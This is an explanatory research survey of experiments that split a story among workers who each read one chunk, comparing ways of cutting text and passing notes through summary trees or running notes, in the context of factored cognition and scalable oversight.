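# Splitting a hidden story among workers who each read one chunk

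## The experiment: a question about a story nobody has read in full

Some researchers who study the supervision of AI systems cut a long story into pieces and give each piece to a different person or language model. Another participant, who sees none of the story, must then answer a question about it from the others' notes. This reading test is relevant to factored cognition, the hypothesis that many workers can solve a hard task together even if each knows very little of it.

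A worker here is a person, or a single call to a language model, that sees only one limited piece of the task. A chunk is the part of the original text that one worker gets. A note is anything a worker writes for others to read, such as a summary, an answer or a list of facts. The root worker answers the original question from notes, without seeing the story. Experimenters compare its answer with that of a whole-text reader, a person or model that has the entire story.

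### Factored cognition and supervision

Much of the work with people comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes of her own time, but runs so fast that her answer comes back at once. If every copy can in turn call on 100 more, about 2,500 hours of work go into the final answer, though no copy has thought about it for more than fifteen minutes. It is an open question whether such a crowd could do what one person does in 2,500 hours, because the copies carry over only what they write down, while a person who spends a year on a problem carries things over from month to month without deciding to.

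Researchers who study supervision care about this because people train and check language models largely by judging their output, and some output is too long or specialised for anyone to judge. They usually call this problem scalable oversight. One proposal is to break the judgement into parts that a person can manage. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, took this approach when they trained OpenAI models to summarise books by summarising summaries, but left open how far natural tasks can be divided this way. The idea persists in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which would permit delegation only where somebody can verify the outcome precisely. That condition is hard to meet with fiction, because nobody can tell whether a summary of two pages has kept the right things without knowing the other pages.

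### Why stories, and which ones

An oversight experiment needs a task that is too large for the workers but whose answer the experimenter knows. Stories meet both requirements easily, because someone can read a whole story in under half an hour and give the answer. Because the stories are fiction, workers also can't answer from general knowledge.

The experiment usually uses questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which contains 6,737 four-option questions on 381 English texts. Three quarters of the texts are stories, mostly science fiction, from the public-domain library Project Gutenberg. The texts average 5,159 tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model takes in as units) and are at most 6,000 words long. The question writers read each text in full. Three or five other people then did the same and answered without a time limit, and a majority vote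 settled the official answer. A separate group had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or to search for a phrase. The questions that most of this group got wrong, about half of the total, form a hard subset. When new readers read the whole texts, their majority vote matched the official answers 93.5% of the time.

Many of these questions don't require the whole story. Even in the hard subset, readers rated only 26.1% of questions as needing a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models with long inputs, reused 202 of the questions after some corrections and similarly concluded that a few extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most of them. For such a question, one worker may well have the answer, and the group only has to get it to the root worker. An experimenter who wants to test whether a group can combine scattered evidence has to pick questions that require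 it. The experimenter also has to check the endings, because Pang and colleagues cut about 40% of the Gutenberg texts short to fit their length cap, which may have removed the payoff of an early clue.

Debate experiments use the same stories but let some participants read them in full. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two debaters read the story and argued for opposite answers before a judge who saw only their arguments and short quotations. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. When a story is split among workers, nobody has read all of it, so nobody can point the root worker to the passage that matters.

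### Experiments with people

Ought first tried having people produce answers piece by piece. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from AI research organisations. All but one session used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Participants divided a question into narrower ones, and in most sessions had about 90 seconds for each piece of work. Ought (2018) reported that a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought believed that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but called the sessions exploratory and doubted that they had reached the central difficulty of the problem. It also concluded that the time limit made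 people frantic, and that a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out per piece, would enforce the split better.

In a parallel experiment, programmers each worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, without dividing it into questions, and left their notes and code for the next person. Ought counted four solutions after 281 attempts on 40 puzzles. Little can be concluded about splitting itself from this result, because some of the participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. The design therefore needs a comparison with undivided work.

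In 2019 Ought turned from producing answers to checking them, because checking is often easier and the earlier method needed enormous numbers of small tasks for any interesting question. *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question started a new contest of the same form with another judge. The number of tasks became unmanageable here too. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

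The most informative of these experiments used Roger Ebert's film reviews. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes how an expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false. Quotations supported the claim directly in the simple version and through subclaims in the longer one. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

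Judges who saw a claim without an argument performed at chance, so the claims alone did not reveal the right answer. With arguments, accuracy reached 0.65 for the simple version and 0.69 for the longer one, over 49 claims. These figures are weak evidence. Ought chose the rule for pooling the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and under other rules the accuracy of the longer version fell to 0.59 or 0.55. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought's staff, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote both the claims and the arguments. The results also do not establish that the longer arguments did better than the simple ones, since some judges of the longer ones had more text to read.

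The errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim held that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer had written of "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties, and several remarks across the review made this clear, such as a mention that one character had finished college. No 200-character quotation could convey this, and a judge who saw only the quotations took the words literally. In one review, a paragraph was favourable as a whole, although no single sentence in it revealed much about how good the film was. Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed under one of the pooling rules. Irony and thinly spread evidence caused these problems even though a film review is only about a page long.

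Unlike these experiments, one by Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, divided a long story among its readers. They cut a 4,193-word mystery story into 29 pieces and recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker summarised four pieces, or combined three earlier summaries, until there was a summary of the whole story. Other workers then used the summaries to rate how important each scene was. Measured against the judgments of four experienced reviewers, these workers were almost as accurate as people who had read everything when the task was to pick out eight or more of the most important scenes. Splitting the story cost $70, compared with $40 for having people read all of it.

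That result is encouraging, but rating scenes is not the same as answering a question. The experimenters also helped the workers by fixing the characters' names in advance and letting workers higher up look at a sample of the original text. The choice of story made the task easier too, because a police officer explains the solution in plain words near the end, where a summariser is unlikely to miss it. *CrowdIA* (Li, Luther and North, 2018) comes closer to question answering. Its crowd workers each received a slice of the documents in an invented intelligence case and had to identify a suspect or a target. They solved an easy and a moderate mystery and came one step short of solving a difficult one. But separate documents have natural boundaries, which a continuous story lacks. No published experiment appears to have given people one chunk each of a single long story and asked the group a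 question about it. The direct evidence on that task comes from language models.

### Real limits and imposed ones

When Wu and colleagues summarised books in 2021, they had to split them because their GPT-3-family models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Even a 6,000-token story would have needed at least three readings. Two years later, Michael and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as a debater on stories of about 6,300 tokens. Its 32,000-token window could have held five of them at once. The judges were people who could have read the stories too, and only the experiment's rules prevented it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes hiding the story as a way to give the debaters an artificial advantage over the judge. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), the judge is a model and again sees only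 the debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave judges partial access, allowing them 90 seconds with the passage.

When no reader can take in the whole text, the alternative to splitting it is to read only a fragment, so any reliable answer is a gain. But if the experimenter has imposed the limit, someone who only wanted the answer would give one reader the whole story. The experimenter splits it to measure how much accuracy is lost compared with a reader who sees all of it. Applying that measurement to work that nobody can inspect whole means assuming that such work resembles a story in the relevant ways, which an experiment on stories cannot establish.

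A worker may also know more than an imposed limit is meant to allow. Michael and colleagues point out that their public-domain stories probably appear in GPT-4's training data. This did no harm with debaters, who had the text anyway, but a model worker that can recall the ending is not confined to its chunk. The same problem can arise with people. Many participants in the film-review experiment judged several steps of the same argument, so Ought had to ask them whether they had learned too much and discard judgements accordingly. An easy precaution is to ask the root worker the question without giving it any notes. If its answers beat chance, it has some other source of information.

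### An example: Anna's drink

A newly written story avoids the problem of memory. Take one of 6,000 tokens, about 4,500 words, in ten chunks of 600.

| Chunk | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The opening, with nothing that bears on the question |
| 2 | Paul moves a medicine bottle while tidying his uncle's sickroom |
| 3, 4, 5 | Paul's cousin Anna grows slightly colder to him, with one small act in each chunk |
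| 6 | Anna cools a little more; the narrator calls Paul the kindest of men |
| 7, 8 | Anna cools further, again with one small act in each chunk |
| 9 | A doctor says that somebody poisoned the uncle |
| 10 | Anna thanks Paul for a drink and leaves it untouched |

The question is why Anna leaves her drink. Someone who reads the whole story will probably answer that she suspects Paul of the poisoning and is afraid to drink, though the narrator never says so. The worker with chunk 10 sees only a polite woman who may not be thirsty, and the worker with chunk 2 sees only a considerate nephew.

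Experimenters have three main ways to connect such workers. In a summary tree, workers summarise the chunks, others summarise groups of those summaries, and so on up to the root worker. With a running note, workers read the chunks in story order, and each updates a single note before passing it on. In search by subquestion, the root worker sends a narrower question (a subquestion) to a worker who can read a particular chunk. The root worker often consults an index first, which is a list with one short entry per chunk or storyline.

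A tree's size is measured by its fan-in, the number of notes that one worker combines, and its height, the number of steps from the workers who read the original text, at height 0, up to the root worker. If Anna's story goes through a tree with a fan-in of five, ten workers at height 0 pass their notes to two workers at height 1, and the root worker at height 2 combines their two notes.

The experimenter must also decide whether the workers who read the chunks see the root worker's question, and whether they see the multiple-choice options. A worker who reads chunk 2 without seeing the question writes a question-blind note and has little reason to mention a bottle. The same worker might mention it in a question-aware note, written after seeing the question. Showing workers the options as well would tell them what to look for, because one option would have to be something like "she fears that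 Paul has poisoned it". This would remove part of the root worker's task.

If the root worker answers that Anna was not thirsty, the error may have any of three causes. Perhaps everyone read carefully, but the bottle and the small acts of coldness each looked too trivial in their own chunks for anyone to pass on. This is task loss, the accuracy lost because splitting the story hides information. Perhaps the worker with chunk 9 misread the doctor and reported a natural death, which is local loss. Or perhaps the notes mentioned the bottle, the coldness and the poison, but the root worker failed to connect them, which is aggregation loss. The wrong answer is the same in all three cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to read the notes.

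## Where to cut the story

The chunks of Anna's story are 600 tokens long because that makes ten equal pieces. With a real story, the experimenter has to decide where each chunk ends, which affects how much the workers can understand. The options range from cutting after a fixed number of tokens, regardless of content, to having a language model look for the points where the action moves on.

### Fixed lengths

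Cutting every 600 tokens takes only a short script. Nobody has to read the text, anyone can repeat the cut exactly, and every worker gets the same amount to read. But a boundary can fall anywhere, even in the middle of a sentence. Suppose one falls just after Paul picks up the medicine bottle, and the next chunk begins "He set it down behind the lamp." The worker with that chunk can only report that a man put something behind the lamp, and the previous worker can only report that Paul picked up the bottle. Even though both read carefully, neither can report that Paul moved the bottle behind the lamp.

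Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitSeg*, had literary experts rate chunks from several cutting methods on a scale from 1 to 5. On the books of LiteraryQA, a set of questions about novels, plays and narrative poems, fixed-length cuts scored lowest for boundary placement, at 2.44.

### Paragraphs and chapters

Cutting at the paragraph break nearest the target length takes almost as little work. Wu and colleagues did roughly this in their book-summarising system, which aimed for chunks of about 600 tokens and looked for blank lines and chapter breaks, though it did not always find one. A common tool that tries to cut at such breaks first scored 3.55 for boundary placement in the expert ratings. This kind of cut mostly keeps sentences whole, but a long conversation may run over dozens of paragraphs, so the cut can still separate a question from its answer.

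Ou and Lapata (2026) argue in *Storyline Trees* that chapters are a poor unit for splitting a story, because authors often end them for reasons of pacing or style. A chapter may hold several storylines in one novel and a single small episode in another, so the workers' loads are uneven. A chapter that ends on a cliffhanger also puts the danger and its outcome in different chunks. Chapters in the novels they used averaged 3,841 tokens. At that length, a typical QuALITY story would barely be split, since it would make only one or two chunks.

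### Changes of topic

Other methods look for places where the subject changes. TextTiling (1997) compares the vocabulary of neighbouring blocks and cuts where they have few words in common. Semantic chunking uses a model to turn each stretch of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cuts where neighbouring stretches differ most. Both methods need little computation, although semantic chunking requires an extra model.

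Neither method detects events. If a visitor to the sickroom talks first about the weather and then about the uncle's will, a cut at the change of topic splits the visit. Two visits a week apart may be worded so similarly that they end up in one chunk.

These methods can also produce fragments. Zhang and colleagues tested one in which a language model decides, sentence by sentence, whether to cut. Its chunks got an overall rating of 3.03, compared with 3.43 for fixed-length chunks. The rating rose to 4.23 when a merging step was added, so many of the original chunks were probably too short to contain a whole event.

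### Scenes

Here, a scene is a continuous stretch of narrative in which the time, place and focus, usually a particular set of characters, stay roughly the same. A new scene begins when one of them changes. Ou and Lapata gave a language model one chapter at a time and had it mark the last sentence of each scene. This requires the model to read the entire book once. Their scenes averaged 465 tokens.

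They then compared scenes with the other units on questions about whole novels. Qwen3-30B answered the questions without answer options. It used an index of storylines to look up passages of the original text over several rounds. The number of passages per round varied so that each unit supplied roughly the same amount of text.

| Unit | Average tokens | Units per round | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
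|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters | 3,841 | 3 | 30.37% | 46.07% | 55.81% |
| TextTiling segments | 165 | 60 | 30.54% | 44.60% | 57.01% |
| Semantic chunks | 516 | 18 | 31.54% | 44.85% | 57.42% |
| Scenes | 465 | 20 | 35.91% | 51.45% | 59.51% |

Scenes did best on all three sets of questions. Chapters did worse even though three average chapters contain about a quarter more text than twenty average scenes. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the text is cut, because twenty scenes can also come from twenty places in a book, while three chapters can come from only three. Semantic chunks are a fairer comparison because they are about as long as scenes, and scenes beat them by 4.4 points on DetectiveQA, 6.6 on NovelQA and 2.1 on LiteraryQA.

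Ou and Lapata did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. In their main comparisons, which were between whole systems, the margin of error was about four points on DetectiveQA and two on each of the other two sets. If the comparison of units is about as noisy, the advantage over semantic chunks is clear on NovelQA and borderline on the other sets.

The experiment also differs from one with isolated workers because its answering model read many original passages at a time, whereas a root worker reads only notes. If a bad cut split an event, the model could still look up both halves. Workers who each read one chunk can't do that, so bad cuts may hurt them more, but nobody appears to have measured this.

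Scenes also complicate the experiment because the model that finds them reads a whole chapter, about eight times as much text as the average scene, and so sees more than any worker does. This is harmless if only the positions of the cuts reach the workers. But Ou and Lapata's model also wrote a title, a synopsis and a statement of significance for each scene, with the last explaining the scene's role or implicit meaning. If a worker received such a statement for chunk 2 of Anna's story, it might reveal that the bottle is important. An experimenter who wants to measure how much splitting hurts performance should discard these descriptions, or count them as notes from a worker with a larger chunk.

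### How much better boundaries help

Zhang and colleagues' system, LitSeg, uses more than scenes to choose where to cut. It first has a language model list the events in a chapter, separate the storylines and find the turning points. Experts rated its boundaries 4.66 out of 5 on LiteraryQA. Searching its chunks also found passages more relevant to the questions, with an automatic relevance score of 0.799, compared with 0.654 for fixed-length chunks and 0.752 for the best rival method.

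The answers improved much less than the boundary ratings, which rose by more than two points. With LitSeg's chunks, a model answered 45.0% of the LiteraryQA questions correctly, compared with 43.8% for the best rival and 41.8% for fixed-length chunks. Zhang and colleagues argue that automatic marking penalises rich answers, and they also had experts compare answers in pairs. The experts showed a modest preference for answers based on a smaller version of LitSeg, choosing them in 61.8% of comparisons with answers based on fixed-length chunks.

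Cutting at paragraph breaks likewise raised the boundary rating, from 2.44 to 3.55, but accuracy was 41.5%, no better than with fixed lengths. A cut that looks right to a literary reader therefore may not lead to better answers.

LitSeg also took about seven hours on one graphics processor to cut the LiteraryQA test books, and the smaller version took about two and a half. Most of its narrative theory may be unnecessary. With no special training and only a plain instruction to segment the text, the model behind the smaller version reached 43.8% accuracy, compared with 44.6% when its instructions included the full theory. For a short story, a plain request to mark changes of scene is probably enough, and a person can check the result in a few minutes.

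### Repairs at a boundary

Whatever the unit, some cuts will fall in bad places. A common remedy is to overlap neighbouring chunks, so that an event at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, tried this with Llama-70B on inputs of 128,000 tokens, with neighbouring chunks sharing 1,000 tokens. With the overlap, the score for answering questions about long English texts fell from 0.63 to 0.54 for chunks of 16,000 tokens, and from 0.55 to 0.53 for chunks of 4,000. The score for naming a masked speaker in a dialogue script stayed at 0.07 with the larger chunks and 0.05 with the smaller ones.

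Xu and colleagues call the effects of overlap mixed and generally marginal. They suggest that repeated text can give redundant or conflicting information to the model that combines the notes, which might explain the fall from 0.63 to 0.54, but they did not test this. The lack of any gain is less surprising, because an input of 128,000 tokens in chunks of 16,000 has only seven internal boundaries, and few answers are likely to depend on text that crosses one. The clues to a speaker's identity may be scattered through a whole script, and a thousand shared tokens can't bring them together. No reasonable overlap could put Paul's bottle in the same chunk as Anna's drink, either. Overlap can also mislead a root worker who has to count something, because two workers may report the same event.

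Reading past the boundary avoids the double counting. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small model to divide long documents among copies of itself. Each copy handles the items that start in its range. If the last item runs past the end of the range, the copy reads another 200 tokens at a time until the item is complete. The next copy skips that item because it started in an earlier range.

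The training data were mostly records, and the tests relied heavily on planted facts, word counts and short items to classify, so the evidence does not extend to stories. The end of a record is obvious, but the end of a quarrel is harder to identify, and a worker who keeps reading until Anna's coldness resolves would read to the last page. For stories, the rule needs a visible stopping point, such as the next change of time or place, and a limit on the extra reading. The next worker also has to know where the previous one stopped.

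Another remedy, from LitSeg, is to let two chunks share a boundary sentence and to let a chunk include sentences from elsewhere in the same chapter, such as one that names a man who appears in the chunk only as "he". This uses less text than a fixed overlap and can reach further back. But someone who has read the chapter must choose the sentences, and the choice can reveal which earlier details matter.

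### Earlier summaries, and a dance mistaken for a proposal

Workers can also receive summaries of what came before. Wu and colleagues gave each model worker as many of the most recent summaries as would fit. In early trials, this helped the model predict human-written summaries. Supplying the earlier text itself worked less well, because so little of it fitted. A 2,048-token window has about 1,300 tokens left after a 600-token chunk and room for a 128-token summary. That is enough for ten full-length summaries, which cover about 6,000 tokens of the book, or for about two chunks of original text.

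The summaries did not prevent a well-known mistake. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the worker not having read the rest of the book. But unless the example comes from an early trial, the worker had summaries of roughly the preceding 6,000 tokens, and few chapters of the novel are longer than that.

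There are at least two possible explanations. Each summary had to be between a fifth and a tenth of the length of its text, so earlier workers may have left out the dancing because it seemed unimportant. They could not know that a later sentence would depend on it. Alternatively, a summary may have mentioned a ball, but the worker ignored it and chose the more familiar meaning of the phrase. In that case, better summaries would not have helped.

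An experimenter can tell the two causes of such an error apart by adding a sentence to the earlier summaries saying that the guests are dancing, then running the same chunk again. If the proposal disappears, the earlier summaries were at fault; otherwise the worker misread its input, which is local loss. The check is worth making because the mistake can spread. Workers higher up see only the summary, and workers reading the next chunks may receive the false engagement as part of the story so far.

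Using earlier summaries also prevents workers from reading their chunks at the same time, because each has to wait for the ones before it.

### Moving the cuts

If the chunk had begun a few lines earlier, it might have included the dancing, and the mistake might never have happened. Wu and colleagues varied the chunk boundaries at random and found "significant variation in the summaries", even when the model always chose its most likely next word. They give no figure for the variation and did not measure its effect on answers. But answers based on the summaries may also change with the cut, in which case the accuracy measured from a single cut depends partly on luck.

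The remedy is to run several cuts and report the spread. For Anna's story, the experimenter could move every boundary by 120, 240, 360 and then 480 tokens, asking the same question after each shift, which makes five cuts including the original. The report should give the average accuracy and the range, and list the questions whose answers changed. One cut should also be repeated unchanged, because the answers of models and people vary anyway, and only variation beyond that can be due to the boundaries.

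The same caution applies to comparisons between units. Ou and Lapata calculate the margins of error for their main results by resampling the questions, so those margins do not include variation from where the story is cut. A two-point lead for scenes over chunks would mean little if moving the chunk boundaries changed the chunks' score by three points.

With model workers, five cuts take five times as much computing as one. With people, five cuts also require five groups of readers, because someone who has read one chunk would bring part of the story to the next.

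## Passing notes: summary trees and running notes

After cutting the story, the experimenter must choose either a summary tree or a running note to pass what the workers write to the root worker. In the experiments below, language models wrote the notes, nearly always about novels or scripts, and the results were usually judged by people.

### The summary tree

The best-documented summary tree is the book summariser that Wu and colleagues built from GPT-3 models. It follows a short procedure that calls on itself:

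1. If a text is short enough for one worker, that worker summarises it.
2. If not, divide the text into parts of similar length and apply the whole procedure to each part, in story order.
3. When every part has a summary, join the summaries in order and give them to another worker to summarise.

A longer book produces a taller tree. Every worker summarises a few pages, either of the novel or of other workers' notes, so one model could do all the work. A model trained only on the opening chunks of each book, and on merging the notes from them, summarised whole books about as well as one trained on full trees.

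Dividing the work also made supervision practical. A person needed more than twelve hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over fifty times as long as one piece took.

An average book had about 200 chunks of 600 tokens. Workers at height 1 each combined 10 to 13 notes, workers above them each combined at most eight, and the root worker was usually at height 3. Each note also had a maximum length, so one can calculate how much of a book could reach the root.

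| Stage | Pieces | Most tokens per piece | Most tokens in total | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 200 | 600 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Notes from height 0 | 200 | 128 | 25,600 | 21% |
| Notes from height 1 | 20 | 192 | 3,840 | 3.2% |
| Notes from height 2 | 3 | 384 | 1,152 | 0.96% |

The root worker therefore received at most about 1,150 tokens, which is under 1% of the book and fewer than six tokens per chunk. It probably received fewer, because notes near the top were usually closer to 192 tokens than to the 384 allowed.

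A short story loses much less than a novel. Under the same limits, the ten chunks of Anna's story would produce up to 1,280 tokens of notes, about a fifth of the story, and one worker could read them all at once. To shrink a short story as much as a novel, an experimenter would have to limit the root worker to about 60 tokens.

### What the notes were good for

Wu and colleagues tested the tree on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which were in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Their average rating was well below that of the human summaries.

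The raters' most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters and credited actions to the wrong person. Some summaries also missed the point of the book, including one of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. The model handled flashbacks badly and tended to dwell on the early part of a book. For a root worker, mixed-up characters are the worst of these faults. If a worker wrongly writes that Anna moved the medicine bottle, nobody higher up can find the mistake, because they read no original text.

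In a second test, closer to the reading experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the notes to a separate question-answering model, along with questions about books and film scripts from the NarrativeQA dataset. The model scored 18.47 when it answered from the single summary at the top of the tree and 21.03 when it answered from the joined notes one level down. These are ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The last round of summarising therefore removed information that some answers needed. In a reading experiment, the root worker should answer from the notes it receives without first condensing them into one summary.

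The answering model sometimes inferred things the notes didn't state. For example, it named England as the country when the notes mentioned only London. Smaller answering models did substantially worse with the same notes, so a weak root worker can do badly even when the notes are good.

These scores probably overstate how well the tree works. The NarrativeQA questions come from Wikipedia plot summaries, so they are likely to concern the events that a summariser would keep. Some of the information in the notes may also have come from the summariser's memory rather than the text. The summariser was a GPT-3 model, and when Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 the questions without any notes, it matched or beat the best published systems on most measures.

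Direct evidence shows that this happened with other books. Wu and colleagues changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, but the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although the altered text gave him another name. A summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters from the main trilogy who are not in the prequel. An experimenter can catch the clearest cases by searching each note for names that are not in the worker's chunk.

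Even with this possible help, answers based on the tree's notes scored lower on ROUGE-L than those from a system with about a hundredth of the parameters, which looked up passages in the original text and scored 32.0.

### Showing workers the question

The workers in that test wrote their notes without seeing the question. Wu and colleagues also ran a small test of a question-aware tree on 100 NarrativeQA questions. They told every worker to answer the question from the text it was given or, if it found no answer, to summarise whatever was relevant.

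With the question, the text at the top of the tree gave a correct answer for 29 of the 100 questions, compared with 10 without it. Another 8 questions with it and 12 without it had answers that were partly correct or that a reader could infer. Counting those as well narrows the gap from 19 questions to 15.

The sample is small, and Wu and colleagues judged the answers themselves. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 19-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. Showing workers the question therefore very likely helped, but how much is uncertain. Both totals may also be too low, because many NarrativeQA questions seemed to belong to a different book from the one supplied.

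The comparison may overstate how much workers in a reading experiment lose by taking notes without knowing the question. In the question-blind tree, the root worker did not know the question either, so it wrote a general summary, and the researchers checked whether that summary contained the answer. A better baseline would keep the other workers blind but let the root worker answer the question from their notes. The root worker would probably get more than 10 right, since the notes one level below the root were more useful than the final summary.

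With question-aware notes, the whole tree has to run again for each question. A tree with 200 chunks needs about 224 calls, so 30 questions about the same book would take about 6,720. With question-blind notes, the workers below the root write their notes once and only the root has to run again for each question, so the total is about 253 calls.

Workers who see the question also learn something about the rest of the story. For example, the worker with chunk 2 of Anna's story would know from the question that Anna will later leave a drink untouched. This slightly breaks the rule that each worker knows only one chunk, so the experimenter should report which kind of note the workers wrote.

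A worker writing question-aware notes may answer too soon if told to answer whenever possible. For example, the worker with chunk 10 might report that Anna was not thirsty, and a worker higher up might prefer that definite statement to a vague remark about a bottle. Asking workers for facts that could bear on the question, instead of an answer, reduces this risk and leaves the conclusion to the root worker.

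### The running note

A running note requires only one rule. Call the chunks c₁, c₂ and so on, the question q, and the note after chunk i nᵢ. Each worker then produces

nᵢ = update(nᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, q)

starting from an empty note, and the root worker answers from the last one. For a question-blind running note, leave out q. The note has a maximum length, so once it is full, anything new has to replace or shorten something old.

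*Chain of Agents* (2024) follows this pattern. Each worker receives a chunk, the question and the previous worker's message, and writes a message for the next. A separate manager, the root worker, writes the answer from what the chain has produced. The last worker reads only one chunk and a note that has passed through everyone before it, so *Chain of Agents* overstates when it claims that this worker "can read the full input" however long it is.

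In *MemAgent* (2025), one model reads the document as a stream of segments and rewrites a short memory after each. Since the model sees only the current segment and the memory, each step counts as a separate worker. The memory is ordinary text, so an experimenter can read it at any point. The amount of text in view stays constant, so computing time grows only in proportion to the document's length. The model learns what to keep through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. *MemAgent* describes the outcome as "near-lossless", but a story can be a hard test of that claim, because the importance of a detail may not be clear until hundreds of pages later.

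Running notes suit facts that change as the story goes on, such as who has a letter or whether two characters are still friends. The worker who reads about a quarrel already has a note that the characters are friends, and can update it. In a summary tree, the friendship and the quarrel may reach different workers, and a worker higher up has to work out that the quarrel ended the friendship.

A later worker can also correct a running note. A worker who read on in the *Pride and Prejudice* chapter could have removed the false proposal of marriage. A worker in the tree can see the earlier summary but cannot change it. However, a later worker can also introduce errors into a running note that was right.

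Running notes are most likely to lose early details, because every later worker has a chance to drop them. If each update keeps a given detail 99% of the time, a detail from the first chunk of a 200-chunk book has about a 14% chance of surviving all 199 updates and reaching the root worker. A detail from chunk 190 has about a 90% chance. In a summary tree of height 3, both details pass through three notes, so their place in the book matters little, but each note compresses far more than an update does. Real details don't disappear at a constant rate. Later chunks keep repeating the important ones, which makes them more likely to survive than a medicine bottle that is mentioned only once.

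In 2026, Ou and Lapata compared a running note with direct reading. They ran the *MemAgent* procedure on two Qwen3 models, apparently without MemAgent's special training. For direct reading, the same models received the whole book, cut short if it was too long. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
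| Smaller model, direct reading | 30.87 | 48.78 | 56.48 |
| Smaller model, running note | 27.35 | 40.06 | 52.65 |
| Larger model, direct reading | 33.72 | 51.81 | 60.24 |
| Larger model, running note | 30.03 | 56.32 | 61.21 |

With the smaller model, the running note scored worse on all three sets. With the larger one, it scored 4.5 points better on NovelQA and 1 point better on LiteraryQA, but 3.7 points worse on DetectiveQA. Judging by the margins of error in the study's main comparisons, the NovelQA differences are clear for both models. The larger model's gain on LiteraryQA could be chance, and so could either DetectiveQA loss on its own.

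The reversal on NovelQA suggests that a running note depends heavily on the workers' ability. NovelQA also has the longest books, averaging 187,000 tokens, compared with 115,000 for LiteraryQA and 88,000 for DetectiveQA. Because models use a text less effectively as it gets longer, a good running note may beat direct reading when the text is too long for the model to handle well.

DetectiveQA requires readers to combine clues, many of which probably seem unimportant when they first appear. Workers dropping early clues would explain the losses there. But DetectiveQA also has the shortest books, where direct reading should work best, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

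### Tree against running note

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, ran both schemes on 100 recently published books averaging 190,000 tokens. Trees produced the more coherent summaries. Four experienced proofreaders marked whatever confused them in summaries by GPT-4, and they marked 353 errors in those from trees and 840 in those from running notes. The researchers had thought that trees might produce the less coherent summaries, because workers late in a book would not know what had come before.

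The most common fault was mentioning a person or thing without enough explanation. This occurred 7.3 times per 100 sentences with running notes and 3.7 times with trees. Summaries made with running notes also left out the reason for an action more than twice as often. Both methods produced about one outright contradiction per 100 sentences. Chang and colleagues suggest that updating is harder than merging, because the worker has to decide what to take from the chunk, what to drop from the note and whether to reorganise the rest.

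They then had GPT-4 look for the same faults in summaries by several models. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found no faults.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Summary tree | Running note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

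Keeping a running note instead of a summary tree hurt the weaker models most. A small Llama 2 model could not do it at all, and copied text from the chunks until it ran out of room. With Claude 2, larger chunks removed the difference between the two methods. A book of average length makes about 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000, so the note went through far fewer updates. However, with the larger chunks Claude 2 left out important material from the beginning or middle of a book. In one family saga it omitted the whole story of the first generation.

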